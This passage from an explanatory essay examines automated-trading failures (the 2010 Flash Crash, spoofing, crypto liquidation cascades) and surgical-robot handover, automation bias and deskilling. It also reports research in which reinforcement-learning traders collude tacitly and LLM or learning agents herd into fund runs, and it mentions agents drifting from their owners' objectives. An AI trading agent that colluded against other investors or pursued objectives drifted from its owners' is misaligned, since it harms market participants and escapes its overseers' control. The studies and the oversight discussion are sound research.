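High-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. It kept volume extremely high, so a program that measured only volume would not have detected that standing offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts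 remained, and the fund's program alone, at its average pace until then, would have used them up in under half a minute.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to act when a chain of orders was about to push the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Some sellers held back, and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

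By then the fall had spread to the stock market, because other firms had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Many market makers' programs had paused automatically, and their staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. They didn't know whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, or whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some offered worse prices and others left the market. Some tried trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

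Small investors' orders made this worse. Some firms that normally fill many of these orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. Many investors had also left stop-loss orders, which are meant to limit losses by selling automatically if a share falls to a certain price. Once triggered, a stop-loss order usually sells at the best price available. For some shares, that price was one cent, a placeholder that a market maker had entered only to meet its duty to always quote a price. Other investors bought at placeholders of up to $100,000.

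Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded were sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But investors also made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. Someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price did not meet the 60 per cent cut-off, so they had to bear the loss. The crash supports premise 2 better than Knight's failure does, because many of the people affected were ordinary savers who had no part in the programs.

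The cap that would have stopped Knight's router would have helped less here, because the fund intended to sell all 75,000 of its contracts, whereas Knight never meant to buy billions of dollars of shares. A limit on how fast the fund sold might have helped, but to set one, someone would have had to realise beforehand that trading volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers.

### The dispute over the cause

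CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the official account the day after the report's date. It called the fund's orders legitimate and pointed out that they made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

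The company had an interest in showing that its own market was not at fault, but its figures are consistent with the official report. They are less convincing as a defence of the program, because they compare the fund's sales with a volume that high-frequency traders had inflated. A program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume would also be expected to have a low share, as in the second row of the table above.

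Net sales are a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. That left a gap of about 30,000 contracts, and the fund's program had sold 35,000, enough to account for all of it. Prices might still have fallen without the program, because other investors together sold even more, and some of the buyers may have come only because prices had fallen.

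The role of high-frequency traders is harder to judge. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because these traded the most and never held large positions for long. They classed about 190 less active accounts with similar trading patterns as market makers.

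For each second, the researchers compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price during that second and the 20 before it. They then tested whether the pattern from the first three days held during the crash. The market makers' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' pattern showed no clear change as prices fell. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days.

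The high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse, because their usual habits could do harm on such an unusual day. They tended to buy in the same seconds that prices rose and sell in the same seconds that prices fell. On the three earlier days, they made about 34 per cent of all sales in which the seller accepted a standing offer to buy, but 55 per cent of those made just before the best such offer disappeared and the price dropped. Selling early protects the seller, but it uses up the offers that slower traders were counting on. Market makers, by contrast, kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause.

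In the abstract of a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues stated more directly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. In the 2017 version, they say that their comparison of holdings and prices can't establish cause, because holdings and prices affect each other. The paper is also not an independent check on the regulators' account, which drew partly on the researchers' preliminary analysis.

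Kirilenko and colleagues mention a claim by the data company Nanex that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down. If so, firms that would normally have bought the cheap futures may have stopped, which would explain why so few buyers appeared.

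### The trader who faked his orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. A large fake order to sell makes other traders think the price is about to fall. They lower their prices, and the spoofer can buy more cheaply.

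Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He was the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in American futures markets, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He admitted using an automated program, among other methods, and making at least $12.8 million, NDTV reported. In a parallel civil case, the CFTC alleged that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014 and proposed $38 million in sanctions (MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016)).

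Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud, but his plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. If he manipulated the market on at least a dozen days and it crashed on only one of them, his fake orders can't have been enough by themselves to cause a crash. They may still have mattered on a day when buyers were already scarce. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed". Prosecutors asked the judge to spare him more prison because he had helped them catch other manipulators, and she sentenced him to a year of home detention.

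The trade records used by Kirilenko and colleagues can't settle the matter because they leave out unfilled orders, such as a spoofer's fake ones. After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators agreed. That statement is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which traces the crash to a sale of futures.

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". He was probably right, but investigators can't measure from the records how much each participant mattered, because nobody knows how the rest would have behaved without the fund, the high-frequency traders or Sarao. Officials also couldn't say why the fund had chosen to sell so quickly, beyond suggesting that it was already late in the trading day.

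*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) notes that the two agencies' staffs published preliminary findings within 12 days. The final report took 147 days. Kirilenko and colleagues submitted their paper to a journal in December 2010, and it was accepted in June 2016. So investigators took months to establish the order of events, and researchers were still arguing about the causes years later.

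Premise 1 fits the Flash Crash better than it fits Knight. High-frequency trading was widely used by 2010, and nobody had shown how its programs would interact with a large seller that ignored price. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by the economists Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the market makers. In the model, market makers take on too little risk to absorb a very large sale because staying in the market all the time is costly, so prices can crash without any bad news. Regulators therefore had reason to expect crashes of this general kind, though not this particular combination of programs.

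### Treasuries, funds and cryptocurrencies

On 15 October 2014, prices of US government bonds (Treasuries) rose and fell back sharply within about 12 minutes, without obvious news. Unlike in 2010, no single huge order was to blame. Banks that dealt in the bonds offered worse prices or withdrew. High-frequency firms kept trading but placed smaller standing offers, so ordinary orders moved the price further than usual. The number of trades stayed high throughout, which again made the market look easier to trade in than it was. Staff at five US agencies published a joint report nine months later but did not identify a single cause.

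In August 2015 the problem was that investors could not tell what some exchange-traded funds were worth. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and investors buy and sell the fund itself on an exchange. Trading firms normally keep its price in line with those shares, as they do with index futures, but they can only do this if they know what the shares are worth.

On the morning of 24 August, after steep falls in Asia and Europe, many American shares opened late, and automatic rules halted trading in hundreds of shares and funds. Suppose a fund holds ten shares in equal value and four of them are halted. If each of the four might reopen up to 20 per cent lower, the fund could be worth up to 8 per cent less than its last known value, so a cautious firm will offer at least 8 per cent less for it. Some funds fell by a third or more that morning, much further than the shares they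 held.

After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares to prevent sudden falls. One morning in 2015, those halts helped push the prices of funds away from the prices of the shares they held, which fits Perrow's warning that safeguards can interact with the systems they protect. A study of that morning's trading, published by the SEC's staff about four months later, details which funds fell and when trading stopped, but it can't show how the market would have behaved without the halts.

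The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 began with President Trump's threat of steep new tariffs on Chinese goods. It spread because many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices, leaving a deposit with an exchange as security. When losses use up most of a trader's deposit, the exchange's program automatically sells the trader's holding.

Suppose a coin costs $100, and the exchange will automatically sell one trader's holdings at $95, a second's at $92 and a third's at $89. Each forced sale pushes the price down by another $3. If bad news takes the price to $95, the first sale takes it to $92 and triggers the second, which takes it to $89 and triggers the third. The price ends at $86. It has fallen 14 per cent, but only the first 5 per cent was a response to the news. The chain continues as long as each sale moves the price far enough to trigger the next.

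Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such bets in about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Some exchanges also closed some traders' profitable positions when the losing side could no longer pay. On Binance, the largest exchange, a few coins that traders had deposited as collateral fell far below their prices elsewhere. Binance valued the collateral at its own prices, so it closed the positions of some traders who would have kept them at other exchanges' prices.

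The exchanges began publishing explanations within days, but they were describing their own conduct. American regulators could obtain complete records of E-mini trading in 2010 because all of it took place on one exchange. Cryptocurrency trading is spread over many exchanges in different countries, and no single regulator can demand all of their records. This makes it much harder to establish which sales came first, or how far prices would have fallen on the tariff news alone.

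## What changes when trading programs learn or act as AI agents?

Knight Capital's router, the fund's selling program in the Flash Crash and the programs that closed cryptocurrency bets all followed rules that people had written. Investigators could read those rules and work out why a program sent an order. Two newer kinds of trading program are harder to interpret. Reinforcement-learning programs find a strategy by trial and error. AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, decide by generating text about the situation they are given.

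### Trial, reward and update

A reinforcement-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets. It tries an action, such as buying 300 shares, and receives a reward, usually the profit. It then updates a score for that action in that situation. In Q-learning, a simple and well-studied version, the program keeps a table with a score for every combination of situation and action. The update is a weighted average:

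new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + ρ × best score in the next situation)

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. ρ, slightly below 1, sets the weight given to later profits, so the program can learn that a trade that makes money now may lose money later. For example, if α is 0.1, the old score is 100 and the trade brings nothing now or later, the new score is 90. The program mostly picks the action with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random in case a neglected action is better. Developers usually make these random choices rarer as training goes on.

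The developer of a trading program that learns chooses the reward and the settings, and the program develops its strategy through training. An LLM agent doesn't need this training in the market. A person writes a prompt describing the situation and the goal, and the model produces reasoning and a decision. The decision can differ between runs of the same prompt.

Nobody has published a good count of how much trading each kind of program does. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited an industry body's review and said that trading firms "for now" use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly. Reinforcement learning has gone further into trading itself. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) mention in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price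 Efficiency* that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, and that large digital platforms have begun to run trading bots based on it.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research bulletin from the European Central Bank (ECB), cites a much higher figure from another report, which attributes 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. That is not far above older estimates for high-frequency trading alone, so it probably includes many programs that follow fixed rules.

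### How learning programs come to collude

Dou and colleagues built a simulated market to see whether learning programs would collude. In each period a new asset comes up for trading, and two programs know exactly what it will be worth at the end of the period. Other traders buy and sell at random, which partly hides the programs' orders. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and raises the price when there is more buying. Another group of investors ignores news and buys less as the price rises.

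The more the programs buy, the closer the price gets to the asset's true value and the less they earn on each share. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares the programs buy. The first two rows below use the paper's formulas for competing traders and for a cartel, but the dollar amounts are invented.

| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
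|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $8 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $6 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 400 | 300 | $7 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Both traders earn more if each stops at 300 shares, but then either could earn even more by buying 400. That incentive normally keeps traders competing. In the simulations, the programs' average profits settled between the competitive level and the cartel level, however much random trading there was. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

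They reached this result in one of two ways. In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the last price reveals whether somebody bought heavily, and each program's table includes that price. Early in training, when the programs act mostly at random, large orders score best. As random orders become rarer, both programs place large orders, profits fall, and the scores of large orders fall with them. Through occasional random orders, the programs then learn that small orders earn more after a small price move. Small orders lead to another small price move, so the pattern continues. After a sharp price move, large orders still score best. If one program suddenly buys a lot, the other therefore buys heavily too, which cuts the first program's profits. This acts as a punishment, although neither program records who its rival is or what it did.

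In a market with a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy for that, but bad luck can still lead the programs to place small orders. Suppose a program places a large order just as the random traders happen to buy too. The price shoots up and the program makes a heavy loss, so its score for large orders drops sharply. The program then avoids large orders and rarely collects the evidence that would correct the score. If the random traders happen to sell, the large order earns too much and its score rises too high, but the program repeats the order until the score comes back down. Only the scores that are too low last, so both programs wrongly learn to avoid large orders, and each earns more because the other also places small ones. The researchers call this second route "artificial stupidity".

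Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. Nearly all sessions ended in the first pattern in the quietest markets and in the second in the noisiest. The programs' extra profits were largest at these two extremes. Under both patterns the market became less liquid and prices strayed further from true values, at other investors' expense. There is a limit to the damage, though. In the example above, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than two competing traders. With five traders the same formulas give 80 per cent, but collusion weakened in the simulations as the number of programs grew.

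Whether this could happen in practice depends partly on how long it takes. A session ended only when both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods in a row, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period lasted one second of the American trading day, that would take from about three and a half years to more than 8,000. If each lasted a thousandth of a second, it would take from less than one day to about eight and a half years. Firms can also train programs faster than real time in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But a program trained that way has learned to deal with simulated rivals and may not coordinate with the ones it meets on an exchange.

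Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, especially for the second route, which Dou and colleagues concede might not count as collusion even under the definition in earlier work on pricing algorithms. But a pension fund that gets a worse price is harmed whether or not the programs agreed on anything. The objection also exposes a gap in the law, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither here. Premise 3 therefore carries some weight for learning programs, though it carried little for Knight, which broke an existing rule.

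### A run on a simulated fund

The same tendency to avoid whatever once went badly can also lead programs to make panic withdrawals. In *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested this with a simulated mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem (withdraw their money now) or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1 for certain. The return from staying depends on the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1. If nobody redeems, each investor gets twice that number.

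Redemptions hurt the investors who remain, because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave. It gives up 1.25 worth of assets for every 1 it pays out. For a fund with a strength of 0.6, the paper's formula gives:

| Other investors who redeem | Return from staying | Return from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

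An investor does better by staying if fewer than 20 others leave, so one who expects a run should join it. Everybody should redeem below a strength of 0.5, whatever the others do, and everybody should stay above about 0.77. Between those values, either outcome is possible in theory, and a sound fund can collapse because its investors expect it to.

The researchers replaced the investors with 30 Q-learning programs and trained them over 500,000 rounds. In a separate experiment, they used 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning, and gave every copy the same prompt, which stated the payoffs.

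| Version of the game | Q-learning programs | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the fund's strength | All redeem below 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may also default and pay nothing | All redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each investor gets its own, slightly wrong reading of the strength | Some redeem and some stay, with too many redeeming | Redeem or stay much as theory predicts |

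The runs occurred in the second version, where a fund with a strength of 0.8 pays 2 with a probability of 80 per cent and nothing otherwise. Staying is worth 1.6 on average if the others stay too, compared with 1 for redeeming. But the programs used an α of 0.1, so each default cut the score for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the score for redeeming. The chance of such a streak is one in 3,125 at any given point, so one is almost certain to occur in a long training run. Afterwards the program redeems, gets 1 every time, and learns more about staying only from random experiments, which become rarer. When the fund defaults, every program that stayed takes the loss in the same round, which probably helps to explain why they switch to redeeming together.

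Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a cold one again. It is essentially the "artificial stupidity" of the collusion experiments, except that the shared mistake raised the programs' profits in those experiments and leaves them with 1 instead of a possible 1.6 here.

The effect comes from the size of the individual losses. When Anand's team let a defaulting fund pay back 0.75 but kept the average return the same, the point at which the programs switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 20 percentage points, to a level where theory allows either outcome. Slower learning only delayed the runs. When redemptions could empty the fund and leave some redeeming investors with nothing, the programs redeemed even more, up to a strength of about 0.95.

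The LLM agents had no losses to learn from, and a possible default made no difference to them. Their written reasoning compared average returns and usually gave the correct number of redemptions at which staying stops being worthwhile, but they had difficulty predicting each other. At a strength of 0.55, some copies reasoned that the others would stay, some that the others would play safe, and some that each would in effect toss a coin. The researchers had set the model to minimise randomness, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make identical copies reason differently, so an outsider could not have told from the prompt how many would withdraw.

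### Would a mix of models be safer?

Disagreement makes withdrawals harder to forecast, but it can also stop a run. If 15 of the other investors leave the fund with a strength of 0.6, those who stay still get 1.07, more than they would get by redeeming, so they have no reason to follow. Similarly, the first programs to sell in a falling market find buyers if other programs have reached a different conclusion. This is the best argument that a variety of AI traders could make markets steadier, and it fits the Flash Crash, in which too many programs stopped buying at once.

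The fund experiments partly support it. When each Q-learning program received a slightly different reading of the fund's strength, the programs no longer all acted alike, and Anand and colleagues conclude that even small differences in information prevent herding. But more programs redeemed than theory predicts, and when the fund could also default and the readings were accurate, nearly all of them redeemed at almost every level of fund strength.

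Different information did not make the 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 reason differently. Once each had its own reading, they all worked out a threshold and redeemed if their reading fell below it. Their choices differed only because some readings were above the threshold and others below. News bad enough to push every reading below it would have led all 30 to redeem. Whether a mixture of Q-learning programs and several different LLMs would do better is unknown, because the researchers did not test one. The researchers want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that firms use, since a stress test that treats all AI traders as alike would miss the differences.

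### From a simulator to a market

Both papers show that a failure can arise under simple conditions, but not how often it would happen with real money. The two trading programs in the collusion study are given the exact value of each asset, which no real trader has, and they face the same rival under the same conditions for millions of periods. On an exchange, rivals change their programs, new firms arrive and staff switch off strategies that lose money. Dou and colleagues found that the result held after several changes to the setup, such as letting the market maker learn too. But they used Q-learning partly because it is simple enough to analyse, and even with this method each program's table has 46,500 scores. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when they circulated it in July 2025.

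The fund game leaves out even more, including a market price and any chance for investors to see others leave before deciding. The LLM results come from a single model, run three times in each setting, and they depend partly on wording. When the researchers removed every reference to funds and investing and called the choices Action A and Action B, fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suspect that financial language triggers a caution that LLMs learn in training. A trading firm's own prompt might make an agent more or less likely to redeem.

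Real trading data would not easily settle the matter either. High profits may come from skill as well as from collusion, and programs may sell together because they are all responding correctly to the same bad news. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know which orders came from learning programs and what those programs had learned. Neither paper reports a case from a live market. For premise 1, this reverses the usual complaint, since researchers have described these two failure modes before anyone has shown that they hurt an investor. Knowing about them early helps only if firms look for them before putting such programs to work. If learning programs already handle a large share of trading, some of the failures may have happened unnoticed.

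### The Bank of England and a market-wide stop

The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in two years. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, asked how firms that use AI models could endanger financial stability. A trade-press account by Global Trading, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, reports that he was concerned about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous programs that human traders may not fully understand. He thought they might collude without being detected, or make price swings worse. In October 2025 he nevertheless told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a possible future risk.

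The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Sarah Breeden rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, and said the Bank was simulating herding in a stressed market. In her June speech, she said that AI agents could amplify a market fall if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design produce herding.

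In the speech, Breeden also raised the possibility of a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that would slow or halt trading across the whole market if malfunctioning AI set off a crash. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that the Bank sees a need for AI-specific rules, after years of saying that existing ones were enough. Breeden was more tentative, saying that more sophisticated governance "may be needed" and listing the market-wide stop among the questions that simulations could explore. The idea does not yet have a defined trigger, a legal basis or anyone in charge of it.

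Such a stop would be harder to design than a single firm's kill switch, which only has to cancel that firm's orders. The authorities would need to know which orders in the market come from AI agents, or they would have to halt all trading. If agents had by then taken over much of market making, switching off only the agents would remove buyers along with sellers and leave the remaining traders with a nearly empty order book.

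Anand and colleagues favour circuit breakers because they work even when nobody knows what kind of AI is trading. One helped in 2010, when a five-second pause gave buyers time to return. But a pause doesn't change the scores in a Q-learning program's table, so the program will place the same order when trading resumes unless the price has changed or someone at the firm has intervened.

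## Can people step in, and who answers for the harm?

A person who steps in when a machine fails has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. This works only if they finish before it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Getting the robot out of the way

The surgeon already controls the instruments of a teleoperated robot, so taking over in an emergency usually means removing the robot, which surgeons call undocking. Staff pull the instruments out of the patient, detach the arms and wheel the machine away from the table.

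In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) timed six hospital teams as they undocked a robot from a dummy in simulated cardiac arrest. The teams learned of the first rehearsal only when they entered the operating theatre. Afterwards they received a flowchart and tried again the same day. Three to five months later they did a third rehearsal, again without warning.

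| Average time in seconds | First rehearsal | Third rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| From cardiac arrest to the start of undocking | 18.5 | 7.2 |
| Undocking | 29.7 | 33.0 |
| From the end of undocking to chest compressions | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| From cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 | 31.8 |

The first three rows don't add up to the fourth because in some rehearsals a team member began compressions while the last arms were still attached. With practice, teams reacted and organised themselves faster, but the mechanical work took as long as before. Even the slowest team, at 106 seconds, met the recommendation to start compressions within two minutes.

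Real emergencies may go worse than rehearsals. The same staff took four minutes on average to undock da Vinci robots from actual patients when there was no emergency, compared with 21 seconds in the rehearsals. Urgency explains some of that gap, but a dummy is also easier to handle than a patient. The monitor in the rehearsals also made the cardiac arrest obvious. Undocking quickly doesn't help with an injury that nobody notices during the operation, such as a burn to the bowel.

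Bleeding is harder to manage than cardiac arrest because acting too quickly can cause harm. One of the robot's arms may be clamping the torn vessel, and a nurse who removes it before the bleeding is otherwise controlled could kill the patient. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked an international panel of 52 people, mostly surgeons and their assistants, to agree on a procedure. Everyone who voted on the point wanted that arm to stay until something else controlled the bleeding, but the researchers had to add a fourth round of voting to settle how to do this. Two-thirds of the panel had experienced at least one emergency undocking, but only 28 of the 52 knew that their unit had a written protocol for it.

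Rehearsal also seems to help here. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a review, describes how teams cut the time they needed by 55 per cent over the course of 20 simulated switches from robotic to open surgery. Slower switches tended to involve more errors, often because staff did things in the wrong order.

A robot that moves by itself leaves the supervising surgeon little time to step in. If its instrument drifts off course at 5 mm per second toward an artery 3 mm away, the surgeon has 0.6 seconds to respond, which is barely enough for a reflex. The robot could alert the surgeon earlier if it detected the problem itself, but *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* found that researchers rarely test how well such robots hand control back to a surgeon.

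### Stopping before understanding

Trading programs do much of their damage while people are still working out what is wrong. Suppose a program loses $10 million a minute, the average rate in Knight Capital's failure, and staff need one minute to notice, ten to find the fault, one to decide and one to switch the program off. The firm loses $130 million, or $30 million if staff switch the program off without looking for the fault first.

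Knight's staff overlooked the early warnings, then looked for the fault before disconnecting the router. Citigroup's trader needed 14 minutes to cancel the mistaken sale, and share prices had fallen within five. In the Flash Crash, the last plunge before the trading pause took 15 seconds. Hübler's teams needed longer than that, on average, to begin undocking the robot in their first rehearsal.

A rule to stop first and diagnose later therefore suits a trading desk better than an operating theatre. A firm that stops a faulty program must still sell what the program bought, usually at a loss, but the loss has stopped growing. The rule works less well when many market makers follow it at once, as they did in the Flash Crash.

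### Trusting the machine too much

People sometimes have time to step in but don't, because they believe the machine. This tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, even when the output is wrong, is called automation bias. For example, a surgeon might follow a navigation marker towards the wrong spot despite what the camera shows.

Much of the medical evidence comes from screening, where researchers can count what doctors miss. In colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Troya and colleagues tracked doctors' eyes and found that, with the software on, doctors moved their eyes less over the image and more often mistook normal tissue for growths. Du-Crow and colleagues found in an experiment that readers of breast scans detected less when they expected a computer to help. Both were early laboratory studies,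 and neither measured harm to patients.

Experience affects when people step in, but it doesn't always improve their timing. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) had people watch a mobile robot and intervene when it failed. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. People who knew how the robot behaved tended to give it more time to recover. Waiting avoids needless interruptions when the robot recovers, but loses time when it doesn't. The type of failure affected the timing more than expertise did.

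### Losing the skill, or never gaining it

Open surgery usually takes more than one pair of hands, so a trainee operates alongside the senior surgeon. At a robot's console, one surgeon can do nearly everything alone. Matthew Beane, who studies how technology changes work, observed surgical training at five sites over two years and interviewed surgeons at other American hospitals. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), he reported that trainees got far less practice with the robot than in open surgery, and that only a minority became competent.

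The successful trainees had specialised in robotics early, which left them with less training in other areas. They had practised on simulators, studied videos, and operated with less supervision than the rules were meant to ensure. Beane's study explains well how trainees miss out, but he did not follow their later patients, so it can't show how many were hurt as a result.

Surgeons who train mainly on robots may also lack practice in open surgery, which they need when they have to convert a robotic operation to an open one. Ryan and colleagues put the rate of these conversions at about 1 per cent of robotic operations. At that rate, a surgeon who performs 150 a year would convert one or two, under pressure each time.

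*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experienced doctors lose a skill they already have. It studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths, and switched it on only on randomly chosen days. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

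The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods, so other changes between them could also be responsible. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see nearly twice as many other patients. The doctors may have been working faster, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good spell ends.

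Two further results in the paper make explanations based on skill alone less convincing. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than the doctors had found earlier without AI, although that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change.

Budzyń's team called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents in the same journal. Van de Sande's group had distinguished automation bias, a mistake at a particular moment, from a slower process in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They think the slower process is acceptable if hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and measure doctors' results with and without it.

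A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
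|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. This is less of a concern for the experienced group, whose results were precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary.

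*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. That is weak evidence that AI will erode surgeons' skills, though the fear is plausible. Beane's concern that beginners never acquire the skill has better support. Manual skill probably matters less on trading desks, since even a skilled trader can't keep up by hand in a crash like the one in 2010.

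### The moral crumple zone

People who have too little time or practice to intervene may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, a human operator who had little control over an accident absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

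The case of Fred Taylor is a good test of the idea in surgery. In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot. The operation tore Taylor's rectum. He suffered respiratory and kidney failure, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later. According to *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), the surgeon had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's operation was his first unsupervised one with the robot.

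Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had three such operations. The company also advised tilting patients steeply head-down, but the surgeon did not do this because of Taylor's weight. The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled before trial. Intuitive went to trial, where its expert witness called the surgeon negligent, and the jury found for the company.

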